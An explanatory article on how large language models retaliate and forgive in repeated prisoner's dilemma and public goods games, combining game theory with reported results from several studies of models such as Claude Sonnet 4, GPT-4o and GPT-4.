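# Retaliation, forgiveness and reputation in language models playing repeated games

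## Repeated games and how a language model is made to play them

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can see how earlier rounds went. Economists, biologists and philosophers use such games to study how cooperation survives among self-interested parties. In the last few years, researchers have also had large language models play them. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned from huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies now build them into agents that trade, negotiate and advise on decisions, so a model may well deal with the same counterpart repeatedly. If that counterpart cheats, the model can retaliate, forgive after a while, or keep cooperating and lose out each time.

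Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, and the theory below concerns that game. A few use other games, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects, and the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to make the same choice but disagree on which one.

### The single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name and its story about two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980 have become standard:

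| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. You get more by defecting either way, so defection "strictly dominates" cooperation. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. But it gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 each per round, which is also less than 3.

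Recent models mostly follow this logic when the game lasts only one round. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each of five models fifty times for a single choice and told them that no further interaction would follow. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 8 times, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated all 50 times. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested somewhat newer models on the prisoner's dilemma and three related games. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B almost always defected.

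A measured cooperation rate reflects both the model and the way it was prompted. GPT-4o never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' experiments, which asked for a single letter with no explanation. It cooperated about half the time in most of the games set by Tewolde and colleagues, who let it reason in writing first. In some of that reasoning, it recognised the dominant action but then chose at random to stay unpredictable.

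### What a future does to the incentives

When the same two players meet repeatedly, the chance that another round follows the current one is called the continuation probability, written δ. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.8 gives five rounds on average. Some papers instead use the stopping probability w, which is 1 − δ. δ can also stand for a discount on later payoffs, which makes little mathematical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "the shadow of the future" as the usual nickname for both.

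The simplest way to see why this future matters is a strategy named grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. Suppose your opponent plays it. If you always cooperate, you expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If you defect now, you collect 5 at once, and from then on the best you can do is defect too, which earns 1 a round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

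Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Defecting gains a player 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so it is no longer worthwhile once the expected number of later rounds is at least one. With δ = 0.8, a steady cooperator expects 15 points and a defector 9. With δ = 0.3, they expect about 4.3 and 5.4, so defecting is again the better choice. A player using grim trigger also has reason to carry out the threat, because once both players are set on defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

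The threshold depends on the punishment. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. An opponent who defects in the first round and then alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²), which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. Under the standard payoffs, then, a player who forgives quickly needs a longer expected future than one who never forgives to keep a calculating opponent cooperating.

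All of this requires that nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know, each has reason to defect in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

Cooperation sustained by grim trigger is one case of a more general result, the folk theorem. Roughly, if the future matters enough, almost any pattern of play that gives each player more on average than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The players need only a shared understanding of the pattern and a threat to punish whoever departs from it. The pattern can be full cooperation, or cooperation in only half or a tenth of the rounds. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version with grim-trigger strategies, in which any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single round can be sustained in a "subgame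 perfect" equilibrium if δ is high enough. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan remains a best reply after every possible history, including histories the plan would never produce.

Permanent defection by both players also remains an equilibrium. Against an opponent who always defects, a player earns 0 in a round by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but not inevitable, and a model that defects in every round is not necessarily making a mistake. Two unconditional cooperators are not in equilibrium, because either could earn 5 a round by defecting for as long as the game lasts.

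It is fairly clear that models cooperate more when they are told the game will continue, at least in the first round. When Pal and colleagues described the same game as lasting "several rounds", four of their five models cooperated in round one in all 50 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41. For Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, this was a complete reversal of their single-round choices. Tewolde and colleagues score their four games on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The average over all pairings of models was 0.07 in single rounds and 0.59 when the game continued with δ = 0.8, so a good deal of defection remained.

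### Axelrod's tournaments and the classical strategies

Because theory leaves so many equilibria open, Axelrod took a more practical approach and invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against 14 entries and then a second with 63, even though entrants in the second had seen the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives (cooperates again with a player who has defected), it does not try to outscore its opponent, and it is simple.

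That result has held up, but only under some conditions. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. Borufsen's entry behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra routines for breaking out of cycles of retaliation. The field was friendly, with a mean cooperation rate of 75%. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% chance that any move would flip by accident, tit-for-tat fell behind Borufsen's entry, which came tenth. In a field of 272 strategies, learning algorithms had produced most of the top finishers, and the best of Axelrod's original entrants finished sixteenth.

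Tit-for-tat scores worse when players make mistakes, because it copies accidental defections too. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting for many rounds. Over a long game with occasional errors, each averages (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they could have had. Tit-for-tat's reputation as the best way to play is therefore based on error-free games against cooperative players.

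Comparing a language model with these strategies requires a common notation. A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round, and five probabilities describe it completely, which are the chance of cooperating in round one and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The table gives six well-known strategies in this form, where 1 means "certainly cooperate" and 0 means "certainly defect". Its last column shows each strategy's first six moves (C for cooperate, D for defect) against a partner who defects only in round two.

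| Strategy | Round one | After both cooperated | After you cooperated, other defected | After you defected, other cooperated | After both defected | Moves against one defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | C C C C C C |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | D D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | C C D C C C |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | C C D D D D |
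| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C C D D D D |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | C C D C C C |

Grim trigger needs only one round of memory, even though it responds to a single defection by defecting for ever. Once it has defected, the previous round always includes its own defection, so it defects again. This cycle could end only if it cooperated by accident.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (1 or 0). It therefore keeps exploiting a partner who does not retaliate, but cooperates again after mutual defection. Forgiver defects only in the round after it cooperated and the other player defected. Both rules depend on the player's own last move as well as the other player's. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) calls a strategy *reactive* if it depends only on the other player's last move.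 Tit-for-tat is reactive, and so is generous tit-for-tat, which has a small probability of cooperating after the other player defects, where tit-for-tat always defects.

### How a model plays

A language model takes in text (the prompt) and returns text, so the experimenter has to put the game into words. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that are now of historical interest. A program converts the payoff table into sentences of the form "if you choose this and the other player chooses that, you win so many points". It adds a record of the rounds so far and a question asking for the next choice. The model answers with one token, the unit of text it produces at each step, which here is a single letter. The program also gets a choice from the other player, which may be a second model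 or a few lines of ordinary code. It then works out both scores, adds them to the record and sends the longer prompt for the next round. Akata and colleagues ran ten rounds this way.

The options have meaningless names, F and J in that study and L and R in the prompts of Pal and colleagues. The words "cooperate" and "defect" have moral connotations, and they are closely associated with the large literature on the prisoner's dilemma in a model's training data. Neutral letters weaken that association but are unlikely to remove it, since the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are also famous.

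Experimenters also choose a temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters each word. At zero, a model should return its most probable continuation. Pal and colleagues used zero for every model except GPT-5, which they ran with high reasoning effort, and still got mixed answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 21 of 50 trials after mutual defection. This could be a strategy that cooperates with probability 0.42, but it could just as well be a near-tie decided by small variations in the computation. Repeating one prompt fifty times measures how much the answers to that prompt vary. Even if all fifty agree, they don't show how the model would answer a differently worded prompt.

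The stated goal varies too. Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own total points. In their basic prompt, Pal and colleagues say only that the final reward is the sum of the points, without telling the model to maximise it.

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any given text, and playing the game does not change them. If the model stops cooperating after a betrayal, it does so because the prompt now includes the betrayal. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is the only kind of learning that takes place within such a game. If the history were deleted from the prompt, the model would play as if it had never met its opponent.

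The experimenter therefore decides how much of the game's history to give the model. Akata and colleagues supplied the full record, while Tewolde and colleagues supplied the last three rounds. The experimenter can also make up a history and the model will respond to it, which would be hard to do as cleanly with human players.

### Two ways of measuring

One method is to pair the model with an opponent and record whole games. This comes closest to how an agent would meet a real counterpart, with a history partly shaped by its own choices. However, it gives no evidence about how the model would act in situations that never arise. Pal and colleagues had their five models play one another, and themselves, in games of "at least 10 rounds". Both players cooperated in every round of all 15 games. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would all have produced these records, so one cannot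 tell from them whether any of the models would have punished a defection.

An opponent scripted to defect partly solves this problem. Akata and colleagues included one that defected in round one and cooperated ever after, and GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. That behaviour fits both grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. As the last column of the table above shows, both keep defecting against a partner who defects once, but win-stay, lose-shift does so because defection keeps earning a high payoff. An opponent that always defects separates the two, because grim trigger defects against it for ever, while win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after each mutual defection. The same opponent also separates tit-for-tat from Forgiver, which form a similar pair. A handful of recorded games can therefore fit several strategies that would treat a future partner very differently.

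The other method asks the model for its choices without playing the game. Pal and colleagues asked each model five questions, fifty times each: what it would do in the first round, and what it would do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The shares of cooperative answers are the five numbers of a memory-one strategy. Researchers can use these to calculate how the model would fare against any opponent and whether its strategy is an equilibrium. Tallies from whole games give this less directly, because a model that sees twenty rounds of history may be reacting to any of them. Its cooperation rate after, say, mutual defection is therefore an average over many different histories.

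Claude Sonnet 4's choices depend on more than the previous round, so asking it about one round at a time misses part of its strategy. Shown only a previous round in which it had defected against a cooperator, it went back to cooperating in 50 of 50 trials. Pal and colleagues then also showed it the round before that. If its defection had answered a defection by the other player, it again cooperated every time, but if its defection had followed mutual cooperation, it defected again in 50 of 50 trials. When both players had cooperated in the latest round, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated every time if both had also cooperated in the earlier round, and never if the other player had defected in the earlier round while it cooperated.

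Several of these questions also put the model in a position it would not have reached by its own choices. Under neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 4 did not defect first, so a prompt in which it has just broken off mutual cooperation attributes to it a move it did not make in actual play. The answer shows how the model continues from such a record, which matters if an agent inherits a history from another system or a person, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do in a game it had played from the start.

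## What models do after being exploited

The most direct measure of retaliation is the probability that a player cooperates right after it has cooperated and the other player has defected. This is one of the five numbers in a memory-one strategy. It ranges from 0, where the player always retaliates, to 1, where it never does.

The score does not measure how long retaliation lasts. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver all score 0, even though tit-for-tat stops defecting as soon as the other player cooperates and grim trigger never stops.

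### Five models and one betrayal

Pal and colleagues measured this probability and the other four numbers for each of their five models. Their baseline prompt listed the standard payoffs for options L and R and what each side had chosen and earned in the previous round. The baseline took 1,250 of the roughly 40,000 requests made across all the experiments. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50.

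| Model | Round one | After both cooperated | After model cooperated, other defected | After model defected, other cooperated | After both defected | Closest named strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Roughly win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
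| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Roughly generous tit-for-tat |

Four of the models retaliated in all 50 trials, while Llama 3.3 70B did not retaliate in 13 of its 50. These results are compatible with a true non-retaliation rate of up to about 7% for each of the four models and 16% to 40% for Llama.

The models differ much more in how long they would keep retaliating. If the partner defected once and immediately returned to cooperating, Claude Sonnet 4 would defect once and then cooperate. GPT-4o would defect in every remaining round, as the older GPT-4 did in Akata and colleagues' games. GPT-5 would have a roughly even chance of returning to cooperation in each round.

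Some of the labels fit loosely. After mutual defection, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 21 times, which is slightly closer to grim trigger's 0 than to the 50 of win-stay, lose-shift. Generous tit-for-tat responds to the other player's defection in the same way whatever its own previous move was, but Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 13 times when it had cooperated and 28 times when it had also defected.

In a long game, one certain round of retaliation is enough to make a single defection unprofitable. The partner gains 2 points by defecting (5 instead of 3) and then loses 3 in the round of retaliation (0 instead of 3). If the model forgives immediately with probability q, the expected loss falls to 3(1 − q), which exceeds 2 only when q is below 1/3. Llama 3.3 70B's forgiveness rate of 0.26 is just under that limit. In a shorter game with δ = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 × 3(1 − q), so q has to be below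 1/6. However, Llama 3.3 70B did not forgive at all when the prompt stated a stopping probability, so its rate of 0.26 applies only when the prompt used the vaguer phrase "several rounds".

Pal and colleagues also tested each strategy as a whole. They call a strategy a partner if it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and no opponent can earn more against it than that copy does. All five strategies were partners in an endless game, but with a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy, Forgiver, failed narrowly. An opponent who defects in every round against it earns 5 and 1 in turn. This averages 3, the same as steady cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, the defector expects to earn slightly more when the game can end after any round.

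Mild retaliation did well among these models. Pal and colleagues calculated how the five inferred strategies would score against one another in 15 versions of the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4's strategy won 12 of the 15 tournaments when strategies also played against copies of themselves, and 11 when they did not. These tournaments contained few players who would defect first, so a strategy risked little by quickly resuming cooperation.

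### Retaliation that earns nothing

A model that defects after a betrayal may be punishing the other player, or it may be protecting itself, since if the other player defects again, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. One of Pal and colleagues' payoff experiments helps separate these explanations. They set mutual cooperation at 10 points, cooperating with a defector at 0, defecting on a cooperator at 10 + x, and mutual defection at x. Defecting therefore earns a player x more points than cooperating in the current round, whatever the other player does. They raised x from 0 to 10 in steps of one.

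At x = 0, a player's choice has no effect on its own payoff. It gets 10 if the other player cooperates and 0 if the other defects. The only effect of defecting is to reduce the other player's payoff by 10. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o still defected in all 50 trials after a betrayal, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 48 and GPT-5 in 46. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in all 50.

Protecting themselves in the current round therefore cannot fully explain what the first four models do. They could be punishing the defector to get better treatment later, or reproducing a familiar pattern, such as tit-for-tat, with little attention to the payoffs. We can't tell which from one-letter answers.

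From x = 1 to x = 10, the same four models never cooperated after a betrayal, but their other choices changed as x rose. Between x = 1 and x = 9, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from cooperating 46 times in round one to 5, and GPT-5 went from cooperating 49 times after mutual defection to 24. GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection 47 times at x = 1 and 5 times at x = 2. These results roughly match theory, which predicts that cooperation is harder to sustain when defecting has a higher payoff.

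Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver for every x below 10. When x is above 5, a persistent defector can exploit this strategy, because it would average 5 + x points a round, more than the 10 from mutual cooperation. At x = 10, where mutual defection earns as many points as mutual cooperation, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to tit-for-tat.

Llama 3.3 70B was the only model whose response to betrayal varied with the payoffs, but the variation followed no clear pattern. It cooperated 43 times at x = 1, 13 at x = 2, 30 at x = 3 and 5 at x = 5, then between 17 and 22 times for x = 6 to 9. At x = 10 it cooperated 47 times, even though cooperation no longer gave the pair a higher payoff than mutual defection.

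### Retaliation against retaliation

A player may defect unprovoked or in response to an earlier defection. A model that sees only the latest round cannot tell which, but Pal and colleagues' two-round prompts also show the round before. The table below covers the cases in which the model cooperated in the latest round and the other player defected. Each number is again a count of cooperative answers out of 50.

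| Model | Two rounds ago, both cooperated | Two rounds ago, other had also exploited the model | Two rounds ago, model had exploited the other | Two rounds ago, both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

When the record showed that GPT-5 had defected first and the other player had then retaliated, GPT-5 nearly always accepted the punishment and cooperated (a count of 46). Its count was 0 in the baseline experiment, which didn't reveal this behavior because one round of history doesn't show who defected first. When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had defected first and been punished, they retaliated in every trial, in effect punishing the other player for punishing them. Two tit-for-tat players get stuck in a cycle of defections for the same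 reason.

After mutual cooperation, Llama 3.3 70B forgave a single betrayal 38 times, but it never forgave two in a row. This resembles tit-for-two-tats, a classical strategy that defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. Llama also cooperated every time after an attempt to end mutual defection had failed, and this leniency kept its strategy from being an equilibrium. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two-round strategy was not an equilibrium either. The strategies of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were partners, which are equilibria that sustain mutual cooperation.

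How often Llama 3.3 70B cooperated after a betrayal depended heavily on how the prompt presented it. The model cooperated 13 times when the prompt placed the betrayal in "the previous round", 3 times when the prompt placed it in the first round of the game, and 38 times when the prompt also mentioned an earlier round of mutual cooperation. The other four models never cooperated in any of the three versions. Their readiness to retaliate is therefore a more robust finding than any particular forgiveness rate for Llama 3.3 70B, but it too depends on the prompt giving no instruction about how to treat the other player.

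### A tournament against 240 programs

Asking models about hypothetical rounds doesn't show whether they retaliate in actual play. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, including those from Axelrod's competitions. They used the standard payoffs and repeated each pairing 20 times. Games either lasted 50 rounds, which both players knew in advance, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The model saw the full history. Unlike Pal and colleagues' prompt, theirs named the game and called the options "cooperate" and "defect".

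Singh and colleagues report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, with an average advantage of "12.6 wins per round". They conclude that the models are nice, provocable (they retaliate when the other player defects) and generous.

The win count is a strange measure of this kind of play. Under the standard payoffs, both players earn the same when they make the same move, and the defector earns 5 points more when their moves differ. A player therefore outscores an opponent only if it exploits the opponent more often than the opponent exploits it. Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match, yet it won both of Axelrod's tournaments on total points. A model that beats many opponents might be punishing them for longer than they defected, or it might be defecting first.

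Singh and colleagues also don't give a retaliation rate for any model or name the models they tested. Their table of behavioural scores covers only classical strategies, and some entries contradict the strategies' definitions. Win-stay, lose-shift has a retaliation score of 0, although it always defects after a betrayal. Always defect has a score of 100, because their definition of retaliation counts any defection that follows the other player's defection, whether or not it is a response.

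Singh and colleagues come closest to measuring provocation in an experiment where the opponent changes its strategy halfway through a game. When a cooperative opponent started to defect, the models' cooperation rate immediately dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. If the opponent did keep defecting, this is mild retaliation, much weaker than the near-certain defection in Pal and colleagues' results. Singh and colleagues describe the same curve as a model that keeps cooperating until it learns that defection is advantageous, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate drop.

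The study also compared the best model with ten people. In its table, the model took 3.7 rounds to recover from a switch and the people took 5.4, but according to the introduction, the models adapt more slowly than people. The table also gives the model a payoff of 4.01 and a cooperation rate of 66.8% in this condition. A player who cooperates that often can average at most 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 ≈ 3.66 points a round, so the two figures cannot describe the same rounds. I would not put much weight on this study as evidence of how readily models retaliate.

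### Paying to punish

In all of these games, retaliating means defecting, which never lowers a player's payoff in the current round and raises it except where Pal and colleagues set x at 0. A player may defect to punish its partner or because it no longer expects the partner to cooperate, and the move is the same in both cases. To test whether a player will give up some of its own payoff to punish, researchers need a game in which punishment is a separate action that lowers the punisher's payoff.

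The usual choice is a public goods game with a punishment stage. Several players each decide how much of their money to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally, so those who gave nothing benefit too. Afterwards, everyone sees the contributions and can pay to take money away from others. Such a fine can target only the free rider, whereas a player who stops contributing also hurts those who did nothing wrong. But the punisher bears the cost alone, while everyone gains if the free rider starts contributing, so a self-interested player would rather let someone else punish.

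A player may withdraw cooperation after every betrayal but never pay to punish. In a group, a player may instead keep contributing for the sake of the others while paying to fine the one who doesn't contribute.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in a public goods game. Level-k theory classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason about one another. Four players each received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Every token put in the pot returned 0.4 to each player, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 but gained the group a net 0.6. In the punishment condition, players could then assign up to 10 points to each of the others, and each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

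In earlier experiments that Teo cites, the option to punish raised final-round contributions in human groups from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. It slightly lowered final-round contributions for every size of Qwen 2.5.

| Qwen 2.5 size (billions of parameters) | Final-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Correlation between punishment received and sent in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
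| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | 0.04 |

Part of the difference from people is how contributions change without punishment. People's contributions fall towards zero, a decline that punishment can prevent, while the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose.

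At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the models also fined high contributors more than low contributors. Only the largest model mainly fined low contributors. Teo suggests that the smaller models react to whichever contribution stands out, because the pattern was there in round one, before anyone had been fined. The 1.5- and 14-billion models did show this pattern in round one, but the 7-billion model fined low contributors more.

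As the table shows, the correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment sent in the next was close to zero. Teo reads this as an absence of retaliation. A simpler explanation is that the models lacked the information needed to retaliate. Players did not learn who had punished them, and the punishment prompt that Teo prints lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier fines. Teo's parser also recorded zero punishment for any answer it couldn't read, and random zeros tend to weaken a correlation.

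The fall in contributions depends on what the sanction is called. The figures above come from a version that called it a "deduction". When Teo called it a "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 tokens in the final round, slightly more than without any sanction. The 14-billion-parameter model contributed between 5.92 and 10.70 tokens, depending on which of four names Teo used. This difference is larger than the effect of adding punishment at any model size. The safer conclusion is that the threat of punishment did not produce the large rise in contributions seen in people.

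Other models of the same generation did spend tokens to punish other players. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 play ten rounds in groups of four. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 fined a player who had contributed 10 tokens when others had given 12 to 15, reasoning that spending 1 token to remove 3 was worthwhile. It had just read a lesson on the importance of immediate punishment, which another model had written after an earlier game.

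The fines could make the group poorer. When Madmoun and Lahlou let each player send a one-word message, the contribution rate rose from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. The pot was multiplied by 1.6, so higher contributions alone would have raised payoffs, and the loss must have come from punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou say that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and fines. With a multiplier of 4, everyone contributed fully and the average payoff rose slightly, from 457.9 to 480.0. Neither version had a comparison group without punishment, so it's unclear whether the fines increased contributions.

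### Free riders in a collective-risk game

Newer models have played a related group game with no punishment stage, where a player can respond to free riders only by contributing less. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ended below 120, everyone lost their remaining units with a probability that the researchers varied between games. Players who split the contributions equally would each need to give 20 units to reach 120.

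Huynh and colleagues tested whether the models respond to others by placing one model among five scripted players who all followed the same rule. The table gives the model's average total contribution when the scripted players never gave anything, when they always gave the maximum, and, for comparison, when the model played with copies of itself.

| Model | With copies of itself | With five who give nothing | With five who always give 4 |
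|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Despite the paper's title, the models adapted to their partners. For every model except Grok 4.20, the partners' rule explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions across games with the three fixed-amount rules, while the level of risk explained very little. But the models rarely chose the most profitable response. With either kind of partner in the table, that response was to give nothing, because the model's contributions could not change whether the group reached the target, but no model did this consistently.

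Only Claude Haiku 4.5's pattern looks much like retaliation, since it gave about half as much to free riders as to generous partners. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna gave free riders less than they gave copies of themselves, but they gave generous partners even less. They seem to have given less when their money was not needed or could not help, which they could do without responding to unfairness. Qwen3-235B gave the most when nobody else gave anything. It gave about 12 of its 30 units after the target was out of reach, when no belief about the other players could have justified the expense.

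## Whether cooperation returns after a defection

Retaliation discourages exploitation, but some defections are accidents, and a player who punishes an accident needs a way to return to cooperation. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat under the standard payoffs, and B defects by mistake in round three.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
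| 3 | C | D (mistake) | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | D | C | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | D | C | 5 | 0 |

In round four, A defects, copying B's mistaken defection, while B cooperates, copying A's cooperation. They swap moves in round five and keep alternating, which earns them 5 points a round between them instead of 6. Only another mistake can end the cycle. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating, but if the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until there is another mistake.

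Other strategies respond differently to the same accident. In the next table, both players use the strategy named on the left, and each pair of letters shows A's move, then B's.

| Strategy of both players | Round 3 (B's mistake) | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C D | D C | C D | D C |
| Forgiver | C D | D C | C D | D C |
| Grim trigger | C D | D D | D D | D D |
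| Win-stay, lose-shift | C D | D D | C C | C C |

Forgiver gets stuck in the same cycle as tit-for-tat, because the two strategies differ only after mutual defection, which a single mistake doesn't produce here. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers within two rounds. B earned 5 by defecting by mistake, so it defects again, while A earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn only 1, so they return to cooperation.

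### How much generosity is safe

Generous tit-for-tat can end the cycle of retaliation because it cooperates with probability q straight after a defection. Once the player who has just been exploited does so, both players cooperate again. The cycle therefore lasts 1/q rounds on average, counting the round with the mistake. With q = 1/3, the average is three rounds, and the pair loses about 3 points in total.

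A higher q ends the cycle sooner but makes deliberate defection more attractive. If the game is long enough to ignore discounting, there are two temptations to check:

- Defecting once and then returning to cooperation gains 2 points and then costs 3(1 − q) on average, as the previous section showed, so q can be at most 1/3.
- Defecting in every round earns 5 with probability q and 1 otherwise, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. It doesn't pay if 1 + 4q ≤ 3, so q can be at most 1/2.

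The lower limit is the one that matters. Game theorists usually write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The general condition is then

q ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)},

which gives min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3 for the standard payoffs.

This limit applies only to cooperating before the other player has made amends. A tit-for-tat player has q = 0 but forgives anyone who cooperates again, and this can't be exploited because the defector has already been punished for defecting. A grim trigger player also has q = 0 but never forgives. An experiment therefore has to test what a model does after its partner returns to cooperation.

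### GPT-4 and an opponent that defects once

To test whether cooperation returns after a defection, Akata and colleagues scripted an opponent to defect in round one and cooperate in every later round. Each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 10 and the cooperator 0. The researchers told the models in the prompt that the game would last ten rounds. The table gives GPT-4's results against three scripted opponents, along with the most it could have scored.

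| Opponent | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's points | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0% | 80 | 100 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 90% | 90 | 95 |
| Always defects | 90% | 45 | 50 |

GPT-4 cooperated in the first round of all three games and never cooperated again after a defection. This pattern fits grim trigger, and GPT-4's steady defection against the constant defector rules out win-stay, lose-shift.

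GPT-4 scored higher by not forgiving its partner, but its partner scored much lower. If GPT-4 had retaliated once and then cooperated, each player would have scored 74. Instead, GPT-4 scored 90 and its partner 10, for a combined 100 points rather than 148. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, did forgive its partner, and their game ended 74 to 74. But it also defected in 90% of rounds against the opponent that always cooperated.

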